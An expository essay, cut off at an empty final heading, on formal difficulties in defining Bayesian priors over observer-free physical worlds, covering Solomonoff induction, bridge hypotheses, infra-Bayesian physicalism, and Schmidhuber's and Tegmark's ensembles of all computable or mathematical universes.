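# Formal obstacles to defining priors over objective physical worlds

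## Priors over observations and priors over worlds

A prior is the set of weights a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. Bayes' rule determines how evidence changes those weights, but not their starting values. According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the usual Bayesian view is that no requirement of rationality determines them either. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to set them by writing each hypothesis as a computer program and giving short programs more weight than long ones.

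Solomonoff's hypotheses describe a stream of data arriving at one observer, whereas physics describes a world that would exist with nobody in it. A reasoner could in principle define its prior over such worlds instead. Each hypothesis would then be a "world hypothesis", a complete description of a physical world that mentions no observer or sensory input. Making this precise is hard, and the obstacles come from probability, computability theory, cosmology and the philosophy of mind. Part of the problem is called "naturalized induction". Bensinger, in *Naturalized Induction*, contrasts it with "Cartesian" induction, in which a strict boundary separates the reasoner from its surroundings.

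### Programs as hypotheses

A universal machine is an abstract computer that can run every program, given as a string of bits. Any ordinary programming language can serve as a mental picture. The programs must form a "prefix-free" set, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. For example, the strings 0, 10 and 110 form a prefix-free set, but adding 11 would break the rule because 110 begins with 11.

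The property matters because it lets program lengths define probabilities. If the machine reads fair coin flips as input, a given program of n bits comes up with probability 2 to the minus n. No run of flips can begin with two different programs from a prefix-free set, so the programs' probabilities add up to at most one. This bound is Kraft's inequality. For the three strings above, the total is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. If every string of one or two bits counted as a program, the total would already be 2. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* uses the inequality to turn code lengths into a probability distribution whose total may fall short of one.

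The description complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) gives the formal definition. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a small K, because a program can produce them with a short loop and the number one million. A million coin flips almost certainly have a K of about a million, because short programs are scarce. Kraft's inequality implies that fewer than one in a thousand strings can be shortened by ten bits or more. K also depends on the choice of universal machine, but for any two machines the values differ by at most a constant.

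For the Solomonoff prior the machine may keep reading input and printing output forever. The prior weight of a data string x is then

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ starts with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where U is the universal machine, ℓ(p) is the length of program p, and the sum runs over minimal programs, those with no shorter beginning that already makes U print x. In other words, M(x) is the probability that a universal machine fed with coin flips prints x first, which is how Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, introduce it.

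Suppose only two programs can produce the string 0101. One is 5 bits long and prints 01 over and over. The other has a 5-bit header meaning "copy the rest of the input", so it needs 9 bits to print 0101 and then prints whatever the coin gives. The first contributes 1/32 and the second 1/512, so M(0101) is 17/512. The probability that the next bit is 0 is M(01010)/M(0101). The repeating program always prints 0 next and the copying program does so half the time, which gives 33/34, or about 97%. After four more bits of the same pattern, the probability is 99.8%. A real universal machine has infinitely many programs that print 0101, but prediction works the same way. The heavier weight on short programs is a form of Occam's razor. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds Epicurus's maxim of keeping every explanation that fits the data, since none has a weight of zero.

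Nobody can compute M exactly, because no general method can determine whether a program will ever print x. M is still a very strong ideal, because its predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable probability distribution generates the data.

### A law of physics is not yet a hypothesis

Every program in that sum outputs a data stream. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes the reasoner and the environment in Solomonoff's set-up as separate processes joined only by an observation channel. Suppose the data come from a camera, and a short program computes the evolution of every quantum field in the universe. That program does not count as predicting the camera data, because it outputs field values rather than pixels.

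The law can enter the prior only together with a bridge rule, which locates the camera among the fields and translates the local field values into pixels. The law and the bridge rule form a single hypothesis that gains or loses weight as a whole, and its length is roughly the sum of their lengths.

The two lengths can trade off against each other. Bensinger (2013), in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, gives a toy case of an imaginary reasoner, Cai, who believes it is the central tile of a three-by-three grid of white, black and grey tiles. At each step Cai sees four patches, one for each neighbouring tile, each coloured cyan, yellow or magenta, and has to guess the next four. One hypothesis gives each shade its own colour, but then the grid needs a rule by which grey and white neighbours swap shades, another rule for black tiles, and an exception to each. A rival hypothesis keeps only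 the swapping rule and puts the remaining complexity in the bridge, where a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black. Both fit all sixteen patches seen so far but predict different patches next.

So a reasoner has to count the complexity of the bridge as well as that of the physics. Bensinger points out that without a penalty for complex bridges, the universe might as well be a single apricot, with an elaborate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. If the penalty is too large, the best theory will be one in which physical objects have the shape of the reasoner's own mental states. Bensinger doubts that any reasoner can do without some bridge, because sense data have their own format and carry no labels identifying the physics underneath. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014) nonetheless calls the division between physics and bridge awkward, partly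 because nobody knows how to weigh complexity in one against complexity in the other.

### Why put the prior on worlds

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel think the prior should not contain bridge rules. Their theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, has the reasoner describe the world impartially and then look for places where that world runs the reasoner's source code. Kosoy explained the motivation in an interview with Filan (2022), *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

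One complaint is that most of a hypothesis's complexity may lie outside the physical laws. Physicists apply Occam's razor to the laws, which are short. But predicting observations also requires a bridge, a translation from quantum fields to what a camera records. Kosoy calls this translation "monstrous", and Kosoy and Appel suspect that it takes more bits to specify than the laws do. If so, the correct hypothesis is not simple, which calls into question why the prior should favour simplicity. Kosoy and Appel add that a bridge to a clump of dust in outer space is about as easy to specify as one to a robot's camera. Before seeing data, the reasoner therefore considers itself about as likely to be the dust as the robot.

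Their best-known example also uses the camera. Someone throws a towel over it and every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and that the fine-structure constant (the number that sets the strength of electromagnetism) then changes. Under a prior over data streams, this change adds little complexity, because "all pixels black" is a very short description of a data string. The same event is enormously complicated to describe in the vocabulary of physics, because a law would have to single out one camera, on one planet, by the arrangement of its matter. Earlier observations don't count against the amended hypothesis either, since it agrees with the ordinary one until the towel lands.

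If the amendment adds 30 bits to the description, the reasoner gives it odds of about one in a billion against ordinary physics, and will not in practice expect a towel to change a constant of nature. Kosoy and Appel describe the uncertainty as high, which seems too strong unless such amendments are very short or very numerous. But the odds are still too high by a huge factor. A physicist would lower them by roughly a further factor of two for each bit needed to describe the camera in full. The same error recurs with every event that is simple to the observer but physically complicated.

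People count it in favour of the theory of evolution, and of theories in cosmology, that they explain how observers come to exist. A reasoner with a prior over data streams cannot count its own existence as evidence for these theories. Each hypothesis in the prior includes a stream of data that the reasoner receives, so each gives probability one to the reasoner's existence, and evidence that every hypothesis predicts with certainty changes no weights. The reasoner can still learn evolutionary biology from other evidence, such as fossils and bacteria in a dish.

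Soares raises the further difficulty that a Solomonoff reasoner must be bigger than any environment it considers, because it covers all computable environments. Limiting it to programs below some length that run for at most t steps per observation does not solve the problem. Checking all those programs takes the reasoner more than t steps per observation, so any world that contains it also runs for more than t steps, and the reasoner gives every such world probability zero. A prior over worlds does not solve this by itself, since a small reasoner still cannot simulate a large universe, but it does allow the formalism to express the question of whether the reasoner fits inside its own hypotheses.

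### The reply from bounded cost

Defenders of the ordinary Solomonoff prior can answer much of this with one inequality. A predictor that gave probability q to the bit that occurs receives a penalty of −log₂ q, so a 50/50 guess receives a penalty of one bit. The prior is a weighted mixture of hypotheses, so if the true hypothesis h has weight w, the mixture gives any data string at least w times the probability that h gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total penalty exceeds that of h by at most −log₂ w on any data string, however long. Sterkenburg proves this as the basic optimality result for such predictors, and Demski and Garrabrant describe the same bound.

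A hypothesis's prior weight w is about 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits, so a thousand-bit bridge rule adds at most a thousand bits to the lifetime penalty. That is the penalty for guessing a thousand bits at random, and a camera delivers that many bits in a fraction of a second. By this measure, even a very complex bridge rule adds only a small, fixed penalty.

Kosoy and Appel accept the inequality but dispute how reassuring it is, because it applies to an ideal predictor that sees the answer after each guess. A learner that has to act can do far worse. In their example, a player must enter a password and gets a reward only if the entire password is correct. A 20-bit password can be described in 20 bits, but finding it takes something like a million attempts because each failure eliminates only one candidate. The example shows that something with a short description can take a long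 time to learn. Bridge rules may not resemble passwords, though, since a wrong guess about how a camera works usually shows up in the next frame.

Their other answer is that the inequality limits the sum of the errors but not when they happen. Kosoy imagines intelligent beings in a universe with simple laws who want to influence ours. They simulate the reasoner's data and write the result somewhere easy to specify, such as a row of electron spins. The hypothesis that the data comes from there has a much shorter bridge rule than the true hypothesis. If it is a hundred bits shorter overall, it starts with 2^100 times the weight, and nothing in the data counts against it while the simulation stays accurate. The simulators can then depart from the truth whenever they choose. The reasoner's hundred bits of error, well within the bound, all fall on the one prediction that leads it to do something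 irreversible. Kosoy grants that the story sounds absurd at first, and it depends on such beings existing and wanting to influence us. The point about timing holds without them, because any simple but false hypothesis that agrees with the truth for long enough does the same damage.

The defenders have a stronger reply to the complaint about Occam's razor. Sterkenburg argues that the Solomonoff predictor is reliable because it gives every hypothesis in its class some positive weight, and that its preference for short programs has no provable role in that result. If so, the reasoner can eventually find the true hypothesis even if it isn't simple. The remaining complaint is about speed, but when Kosoy and Appel published the rival theory in 2021, they had not shown that it learns faster.

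Kosoy also allows that a reasoner with an ordinary prior might arrive at the impartial picture by itself, as one hypothesis among many. But this hypothesis has to refer to the reasoner's source code, and an ideal Solomonoff reasoner has no finite source code because it is uncomputable. Demski and Garrabrant borrow the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase "views from nowhere" for hypotheses that describe a world as if from outside, and remark that it is perhaps strange for a reasoner inside the world to describe it this way.

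### What a prior over worlds needs

The case for an observer-free prior is good enough to justify trying to build one, which requires four parts. The first is a mathematical object that counts as a world. Solomonoff could use programs that print bits, but Soares asks for a set of possible realities that is certain to include the actual one, and notes that scientists of past centuries would have chosen a Newtonian set. The second part is a weight for each object. A preference for short programs carries over only if programs can specify worlds.

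The third part is a link from the world to the reasoner's evidence. A bridge rule is still needed when the hypothesis leaves it out, because a description that mentions no observer gives no probability to a black frame on a particular camera until something connects the description to that camera. Kosoy and Appel make the connection through the reasoner's source code, which requires the fourth part, a test for which computations a world runs. Soares framed the question as what it means for a Turing machine to "embed" an algorithm, and reported that intuitions about it had been difficult to formalize.

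## What kind of mathematical object a world hypothesis could be

A prior over worlds needs a list of things to put weights on. The smallest change to Solomonoff's scheme is to keep the programs but interpret their output as the history of a universe. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Schmidhuber (1997) has a universal machine print 0s, 1s and commas. The strings between commas are the complete states of a universe at successive moments, starting with its big bang. K is then the length of the shortest program that prints the whole history.

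Almost all histories of this kind, like almost all long runs of coin flips, have no short program. A universe with laws is an exception because its program needs only the first state and a rule for computing each state from the one before, so K is at most about the combined length of the rule and the first state.

### Laws and starting states

A law alone usually doesn't specify a single world. *Strong Determinism* (Chen 2022) defines a possible world as a four-dimensional spacetime together with its material contents, and treats a theory's laws as selecting a set of such worlds. *Laws of Nature as Constraints* (2021) likewise treats a simple law as the set of whole histories that the law allows. In *Strong Determinism*, a theory is deterministic if any two worlds in its set that agree at one time agree at all times. Such a theory can still allow infinitely many worlds, one for each starting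 state, so a hypothesis has to add the starting state to specify one world.

The description of the starting state can be far longer than the law. Tegmark (2007), in *The Mathematical Universe*, estimates that about a thousand bits would cover the known laws and constants, while a full description of the universe we observe might take 10^100. Theories of the early universe trace its first density variations to random quantum fluctuations, which no program could compress much. A simplicity prior therefore strongly favours hypotheses that include every possible starting state instead of specifying one. Similarly, a typical whole number n takes about log₂ n bits to specify, but a very short program prints 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. The saved bits are needed again for predicting what we will see, because a prediction has to specify which of the histories is ours.

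Chen looks for a theory whose laws allow exactly one world and so leave no starting state to choose. *The Cosmic Void* (2021) points out that laws that fix every microscopic detail of the starting state are usually too complicated to be good candidates. Chen's one realistic example is a version of many-worlds quantum mechanics in which a simple law fixes the initial quantum state. The single world in this theory is the whole collection of branches, so the theory still doesn't determine which branch we observe.

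A cellular automaton consists of a law and a starting pattern, and the bits needed to specify them are easy to count. The pattern is a grid of tiles, each in one of a few states, and the law is a rule that computes each tile's next state from its neighbourhood. With three states, a tile and its four neighbours can have 3^5 = 243 combinations, and a table with the next state for each takes about 385 bits. A starting pattern of nine tiles takes only about 14. Regular rules, such as "copy the tile to the north", are much shorter than their tables.

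The grid's directions and its single clock have no obvious counterpart in known physics. Tegmark notes that general relativity has no natural global time, which is awkward for any hypothesis that describes the world as a sequence of states. A program could avoid this problem by specifying a whole four-dimensional history in any convenient order.

### Physics that no program prints

Schmidhuber assumes that time comes in steps and that a finite number of bits describes each state. Physics textbooks, however, use real numbers, and a typical real number has infinitely many digits with no pattern. If one constant of nature were such a number, no finite program could generate all its digits, and the world's Kolmogorov complexity K would be infinite.

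The usual answer is that a program can approximate the physics. According to Soares, the Standard Model of particle physics seems computable to any desired finite precision. Tegmark writes that physicists have never measured anything to more than about 15 significant digits, and that several continuous equations, such as the diffusion equation, are known to approximate the behaviour of many discrete atoms. This is good evidence that some program can match our data, but weaker evidence about which object to put in the prior. Simulations with grid spacings of 10^-20 and 10^-40 metres are different programs with different histories, and the measurements made so far might not distinguish them.

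Approximation can also fail outright. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions* (2022) covers a theorem about the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions. For some starting data that a program can compute to arbitrary precision, no program can do the same for the height of the wave at one particular point and time. So a short law and a computable starting state don't guarantee a computable world. But the proof uses specially constructed starting data and gives no reason to think that such data occur in nature.

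Some physicists and philosophers make the broader claim that no computer could simulate the universe. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues for this from Gödel's theorem, which shows that any sufficiently strong consistent formal system leaves some statements unprovable. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that the conclusion would follow only if the universe had to solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next. The reply seems right, because some cellular automata follow a trivial rule at each step even though no algorithm can answer every question about their long-run behaviour. If the universe's dynamics are uncomputable, however, a prior over programs gives the true world no weight.

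### Chance

Many laws give only probabilities for what happens next. A hypothesis can then be a program that computes the probability μ(h) of each history h, and K measures the length of that program. The outcomes themselves add nothing to it, so the law for a million fair coin flips is short although a record of the flips is not. In general, roughly

$$K(\mu)+\log_2\frac{1}{\mu(h)}$$

bits are enough to specify both the law and one finite history. Schmidhuber describes the code that achieves this, which gives short codewords to probable next states and long ones to improbable states.

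If the hypothesis consists only of a probability measure μ, it is unclear what it claims about the one actual world. Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality*, point out that a probability measure gives the sizes of sets of worlds. Physicists often add that the actual world is "typical", but "typical" can't mean lying outside every set of probability zero. In the usual continuous case, each world by itself forms a set of probability zero, so no world would be typical.

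Their solution uses the logician Per Martin-Löf's definition of randomness. A test is a computably specified series of sets U₁, U₂, U₃, ..., where U_n has probability at most 2^-n. A world fails the test if it lies in all of them. For coin flips, let U_n be the set of sequences that begin with n heads. Only the all-heads sequence is in every U_n, so only it fails this test. A world is Martin-Löf random if it passes every such test. A law that requires the actual world to be random in this sense excludes a definite set of worlds.

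Barrett and colleagues apply the idea to Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic form of quantum theory in which particles always have positions and a wave function guides them. They require the particles' starting positions to be Martin-Löf random relative to the quantum probabilities. Any computable series of measurements is then certain to have the right long-run frequencies, rather than having them only with probability one. The series must be computable because someone who knew the exact positions could choose the direction of each spin measurement so that every result came out "up".

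Requiring an infinite history to be Martin-Löf random creates two problems for a world hypothesis. No finite program generates such a history, so it isn't on Schmidhuber's list. And any finite record can be the beginning of a random sequence, so the constraint rules out no finite set of data. Barrett and colleagues accept that long-run frequencies don't by themselves give a probability for a single result. To get one, they add the assumption that the reasoner regards the order of the outcomes as irrelevant to their probability.

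### When two descriptions give the same world

The candidates so far are all particular pieces of code. If someone prints a grid column by column instead of row by row, or swaps the symbols for black and white, the string changes but the world presumably doesn't. Tegmark proposes that the world is what all these descriptions have in common, which is a mathematical structure. A mathematical structure is a set of entities with relations between them, and the entities have no other properties. Two descriptions are equivalent if a one-to-one relabelling turns one into the other, and the structure is the whole class of equivalent descriptions. For example, the numbers 0 and 1 with the rule 1 + 1 = 0 form the same structure as "even" and "odd" under addition, because relabelling 0 as "even" and 1 as "odd" turns one addition table into the other.

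K is then the length of the shortest description in the class. For instance, a definition of Boolean logic can list eight operations, including "and", "or" and "not", or just "nand" (not both), since combinations of nand produce all the others. Time and chance have no special role here. A structure has its relations, so an unexplained starting state or a random event would make the description incomplete.

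Deciding which relations belong to the world takes some care. An ordinary vector space has a special point, its origin, but physical space apparently has none. A space with real-number distances has a special length, the number 1, which also seems to have no physical counterpart. Tegmark treats field configurations related by gauge symmetries, a class of symmetries in modern physics, as differing only in notation. Two such configurations are then one world, but a prior over printed strings counts them as two.

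A reasoner also cannot always find the duplicates. A simple algorithm can compare any two finite structures, but when the structures are infinite and programs define their relations, no general algorithm can determine whether two programs compute the same function. Similarly, a program that checks the digits of a real constant may never establish whether the constant equals zero, because however many zeros it finds, the next digit might be a 1.

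Duplication does little harm when different programs print the same string. Schmidhuber cites the coding theorem, by which the total weight of all programs for a string is within a constant factor of the weight of its shortest program. The theorem doesn't cover different strings that encode the same world. If the prior adds up the weights of these strings, a world with many short encodings gets extra weight, and it is hard to see why a choice of notation should count as evidence for that world.

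### The missing likelihood

Suppose that somebody has settled all this and given each world w a prior weight P(w). Evidence e should change the weight by Bayes' rule:

$$P(w\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid w)\,P(w)}{P(e)}$$

The likelihood, P(e | w), is the probability of the evidence e if the hypothesis w is true. A Solomonoff hypothesis determines the likelihood without any further rule, because the program's output is the data. A deterministic program gives probability one to the string it prints and zero to every other string. If a program prints a world, its output contains black frames and white frames on many cameras, but nothing in the output marks one frame as the evidence.

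A probability law μ over histories doesn't fill the gap. It gives the probability that some camera with a certain description records a black frame, but not the probability that the camera is yours.

Srednicki and Hartle (2010), in *The Xerographic Distribution*, consider a completely classical universe with equations of motion and an initial condition, and let D₀ stand for all the information humanity possesses. If the universe contains exactly one instance of D₀, the theory predicts what we will see next. If it contains several instances with different futures, the theory still predicts what happens at each one, but it can't predict what we will see. Suppose there are three instances, and the next observation is black at two of them and white at the third. Equal weights on the instances give black a probability of 2/3. Other weights can give other probabilities, and no fact about the world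 determines which weights are correct.

There are four main ways to supply the likelihood. The most familiar is to put the prior on pairs of a world w and a bridge rule b. P(e | w, b) is then one if b turns w into e and zero otherwise, at least for a deterministic world. Tegmark hopes to derive the bridge from the structure itself, as an engineer might write a car's manual from a list of its atoms, but he has taken only first steps, such as computing the structure's symmetries. Symmetries can show which places are indistinguishable from inside, but not which of those places is ours.

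A simpler repair sets the likelihood to one if the evidence occurs anywhere in the world and to zero otherwise. It needs no bridge to a particular observer, though it still needs a way to recognise the evidence. But a big and varied enough world contains almost any evidence somewhere, so it would get a likelihood of one on almost any evidence.

The third option is to sample an observer. Srednicki and Hartle add a probability distribution ξ, which they call the xerographic distribution, over the copies of D₀, and test the theory and ξ together against later data. They see no fundamental reason why ξ must be uniform. *The Observer Strikes Back* (2015) states that without some such assumption, "there are no predictions".

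With equal weights, this can weigh worlds the same way as the previous rule. *The No-Boundary Measure in the Regime of Eternal Inflation* (2010) starts from the probability p(z, n) that the universe has some feature z and contains n copies of our data. It gives each copy weight 1/n, so the weights of the n copies add up to 1. Summing p(z, n) over n ≥ 1 then gives the probability of z together with at least one copy. Unlike the previous rule, ξ also gives probabilities for what we see next when the copies' futures diverge.

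The last repair comes from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which uses hypotheses that cover both physical states and the outputs of computations. The question becomes whether the physical world runs the reasoner's own program, and the evidence is the input that this program receives.

### Cai's two hypotheses

Bensinger illustrates what a bridge rule contributes with an imaginary reasoner, Cai, who is the central tile of a three-by-three grid. Cai's data so far are CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, where C stands for cyan, Y for yellow and M for magenta. Cai believes the four patches in each group come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order.

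In the hypothesis with the simpler bridge, black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. The top row is now white, white, grey, the middle row is white, black, white, with Cai as the black tile, and the bottom row is all black. The physics has two rules, each with an exception:

- Adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between a white one and a grey one turns black.
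- A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.

One step of these rules turns the tile north of Cai black, because it lies between a white tile and a grey one. The grey corner swaps with the white tile below it, so the tile to Cai's east turns grey. South stays black and west stays white. So far the calculation has involved only shades and does not assign a probability to seeing cyan. The bridge then translates black, white, black and grey into CYCM, a prediction that can be checked against the next four patches.

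The rival hypothesis has only the swapping rule and a bridge exception for grey tiles to the north. Its current grid has a grey tile in the top left corner.

A rough count of bits favours the rival. There are 24 ways to match four patches to four directions and 6 ways to match three colours to three shades, so the plain bridge takes about 7 bits. Specifying the exception means picking one of four directions, one of three shades and one of two wrong colours, which gives 24 options, or under 5 bits, plus the bits needed to state that there is an exception. In return, the rival drops one physical rule and two exceptions, which would probably take more than 5 bits in most languages.

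The count gives a bit of bridge the same weight as a bit of physics, which is open to dispute. The simpler-bridge hypothesis has laws that work the same way in every direction, while its rival singles out north. Singling out a direction would be odd in a law of nature but quite ordinary in an eye. Bensinger concludes that Cai may be unable to rule out either hypothesis without more data.

A reasoner that learns needs a bridge hypothesis. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* argues that without one, the reasoner Cai would collect visual data only to throw it away. The post mentions one possible exception, updateless decision theory, which avoids bridges by not updating hypotheses at all. The discussion below the post adds that a complete bridge must also cover the physical states in which the reasoner receives no data, such as those after its death.

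### The problem as Soares poses it

Soares starts from what made Solomonoff's problem well defined. It has a set of environments (all Turing machines M that print bits), a score for predictions, and a distribution over the environments. A predictor A gets the score

$$SI(A)=\sum_M 2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,S_M(A)$$

where ⟨M⟩ is the number of bits needed to specify M, and S_M(A) adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that A gave to the bits M actually printed. Soares wants an equally exact problem for a reasoner that uses sensory data to infer a universe which embeds and computes it.

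None of the three parts carries over to an embedded reasoner. Almost no Turing machine contains the reasoner, so it would be strange to score it against all of them. The natural set is the machines that do contain it, but the first obstacle is that specifying this set requires a definition of "embed", which is missing. The score is also unclear, because an embedded reasoner can build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict, and nobody has said whether either should earn credit. There is also no obvious simplicity distribution over "possible realities" until someone defines a possible reality.

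A game in the same report shows why a framework can't leave out the embedding. A box lets each player take one prize. A player who performs a very long calculation can crack the box open and take ten, but a thermometer destroys all the prizes if the player gets too hot. Success therefore depends on the heat that the player's computing produces. A framework in which the environment receives only the player's chosen actions can't represent this dependence.

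Someone who had the right model of the universe would still have to find particular objects in it. Soares considers the goal of making diamond, defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four others, in a world given as a Turing machine. Any accurate model should contain something that roughly corresponds to atoms, but nothing on the machine's tape is labeled as an atom, and in a quantum world the correspondence may have many edge cases. Finding the reasoner poses the same kind of problem. A satisfactory test for either would also have to give the same answer for every encoding of the same world.

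## Priors over all computable or mathematical universes

A theorist can suppose that all candidate universes exist instead of only one. The weight on a universe is then the probability that it is ours, since its existence is already assumed. In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an ensemble of this kind built from programs, and the cosmologist Max Tegmark proposed one built from mathematical structures.

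### The sets and their weights

In Schmidhuber's 1997 paper, a "Great Programmer" runs the programs of all computable universes. Schmidhuber weights each finite history using a version of the Solomonoff prior that counts only the programs that print the history and then halt. The input symbols are 0, 1 and comma, so a program of n symbols contributes (1/3)^n. He uses this prior to predict that our universe will stay regular. Many programs print our history so far and then lapse into disorder, but most are long and therefore have little weight. However, the calculation uses the complete history of the universe as data, which no observer has.

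In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber widens the set to universes that a program can describe by revising its output. The program may run forever, as long as it changes each bit only finitely many times. For example, a program can print a 0 for every program on a list and change the 0 to a 1 if that program halts. Each bit changes at most once, but there is no general method for telling which 0s are final. Each probability distribution over these universes counts as a separate "theory of everything". Assuming only that a program can approximate the distribution in the same sense, Schmidhuber proves that any universe without a short description has a low probability.

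Tegmark's original set is larger still. In *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* (1998), he proposes that every mathematical structure free of contradiction exists physically. He therefore predicts that our world is the most generic structure consistent with our observations, and that our observations are the most generic ones consistent with our existence.

Tegmark grants that "generic" needs a measure over the structures, but he doesn't supply one, even though his own example depends on which measure is used. He argues that three-dimensional space has measure zero among spaces of every dimension. The theory is therefore viable only if observers can't exist in spaces with other numbers of dimensions, and he notes that higher dimensions seem to rule out stable atoms. A measure that favours short descriptions would give three-dimensional space substantial weight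 from the start, leaving much less to explain.

In a 2007 paper, Tegmark considers limiting the set of universes to mathematical structures whose relations a halting program can compute. Each of these structures can be specified by a finite string of bits, so the set is countable. He suggests giving each string of n bits a weight of 2^-n.

### The program that runs every program

One short program can produce all the computable universes. It can't run the programs one after another, because the first one that never halts would block the rest, and no general method can identify such programs in advance. It has to interleave them, which programmers call dovetailing. Schmidhuber's version works like this:

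1. List the programs by length, and alphabetically within each length: the empty program, 0, 1, comma, 00, 01 and so on. Call them A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on.
2. Run one instruction of A₁ at every second step.
3. Run one instruction of A₂ at every second of the remaining steps, one of A₃ at every second of the steps still left, and continue down the list.
4. Save each program's memory between its turns.

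The order of turns is A₁, A₂, A₁, A₃, A₁, A₂, A₁, A₄ and so on, with the nth instruction of A_k running at step 2^(k−1) × (2n−1). The first instruction of A₂₀ runs at step 524,288 and later ones run every 1,048,576 steps, but every instruction runs eventually. The inhabitants of its universe wouldn't notice the delays, because their clocks are part of the computation.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, turns the output into a single string. Each universe is a row in an infinite table, and the program reads the table along its diagonals, so the position of any bit of any universe is easy to calculate. The resulting string is also a computable history, so it appears on Schmidhuber's list as one of the simplest universes.

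The program needs an interpreter, a counter and the schedule, but no particular laws, constants, starting state or record of random events. A program for just one universe usually needs these details, so Schmidhuber concludes that computing all universes takes a shorter program than computing one. *Ruliology* (2023) describes a similar object, the "ruliad", which is the result of following all possible computational rules in all possible ways.

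### Evidence that occurs somewhere

If the likelihood is set to one whenever the evidence occurs anywhere in a world, worlds that contain the evidence keep their relative prior weights, and the one with the shortest program gets the most posterior weight. If our universe is computable, the program that runs every program contains it and is much shorter than a program that specifies any detailed physics.

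Hutter gives an even shorter rival program, which prints the binary numbers in order without spaces: 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on. Every finite string of bits occurs somewhere in the output, because putting a 1 in front of any string gives a binary number. For example, 0010 occurs inside 10010, the number 18. If a finite digital record of our universe is possible, that record occurs too.

Hutter guesses that a program simulating the Standard Model with gravity would take about 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might take a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. A loop that prints the binary numbers takes about 40 characters in a language such as Python, or 320 bits. A prior that halves with each added bit therefore favors the loop by a factor of 2^15,680, which is more than 10^4,700. No experiment could reduce this factor, because the loop's output contains every possible result.

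The string also can't be used to make predictions. Any record of data is followed by a 0 somewhere in the string and by a 1 somewhere else, so both continuations get a likelihood of one. Counting how often each occurs doesn't help, because every sequence of n bits appears with the same long-run frequency, 2^-n, so even a thousand 1s in a row are followed by a 0 as often as by another 1.

Schmidhuber's 2000 paper has the same problem when it brings in observers. Its formula makes the probability of finding yourself in universe x proportional to the prior P(x), for every x inhabited by "a particular observer (say, yourself)". The run-everything universe contains you if any computable universe does, and because its program is so short, the formula gives it much more probability than a universe with only our laws. Schmidhuber could exclude it by ruling that a history scattered among others doesn't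 count as inhabited, but that requires a test of what a universe contains, which the formula lacks.

In *Are We Typical?* (2007), the cosmologists Hartle and Srednicki defend a version of the "occurs somewhere" rule. They write that all we know is that at least one region contains our data. They object to treating us as randomly chosen from a class of observers, since no physical process made such a choice.

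In *Typicality Defended*, Page (2007) agrees that nothing selected us but argues that the likelihoods of all possible observations must still add up to 1. In his example, one region of a universe contains an observer who sees D₁, and 999 regions contain observers who see D₂. Both observations certainly exist, so their existence probabilities add up to 2. But a single observer sees only one of them, and weighting the regions equally gives D₁ a probability of 0.001 and D₂ a probability of 0.999. Page compares this to the way physicists calculate as if a quantum measurement selected one outcome, even if they believe that every outcome happens.

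Page points out that the existence rule gives nearly all sufficiently large universes the same likelihood, so observations can no longer distinguish between them. He calls the rule a cheat, "like putting the theory on steroids". This seems to be a decisive objection to using existence as a likelihood. The weights on the regions still need a separate assumption, which Srednicki and Hartle (2009) later supplied with their xerographic distribution in *Science in a Very Large Universe*.

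Requiring likelihoods to sum to one also defeats the counting program. The program then gives t bits of evidence a likelihood of 2^-t, so a physical theory that predicted the bits exactly would become more probable than the program after 15,680 bits, or about two kilobytes. Including the length of the theory's bridge rule would increase that number.

### Why the weights cannot be equal

Tegmark's 1998 paper suggests giving all mathematical structures the same statistical weight, which seems fair if all universes exist. Schmidhuber replies that this is impossible for infinitely many structures. If each structure has the same positive probability, the total exceeds one once enough structures are included. At one in a million each, a million and one structures are enough. If each has probability zero, the total for a countable set is also zero, because it is the sum of the individual probabilities.

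One could drop that addition rule for infinite collections and keep it for finite ones. The whole set can then have probability one while each member has probability zero. But if the evidence eliminates all but two universes, calculating their relative probability means dividing zero by zero.

Another approach is to give equal weights to the first N universes on a list and let N grow. The resulting probabilities then depend on the order of the list. For example, the share of even numbers tends to a half if the whole numbers are listed as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but to a third if they are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers for each even one. Both lists eventually include every whole number.

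Tegmark's formula for predicting an observer's next perception considers every combination of a mathematical structure, an observer in it and a moment, and counts those in which the observer's past perceptions Y lead to a new perception X. If Y is followed by a black frame in infinitely many structures and by a white frame in infinitely many, both counts are infinite and their ratio is undefined.

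Any prior on a countably infinite set of universes must give some more weight than others. At most a million of them can have a weight of one in a million or more. Since only finitely many descriptions are shorter than any given length, universes whose shortest descriptions are long enough must all have low weights. This weak form of Occam's razor needs no further assumptions, but it doesn't require the simpler of two particular universes to weigh more, or establish that weights should fall as 2^-n with description length n.

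### Universes without a finite description

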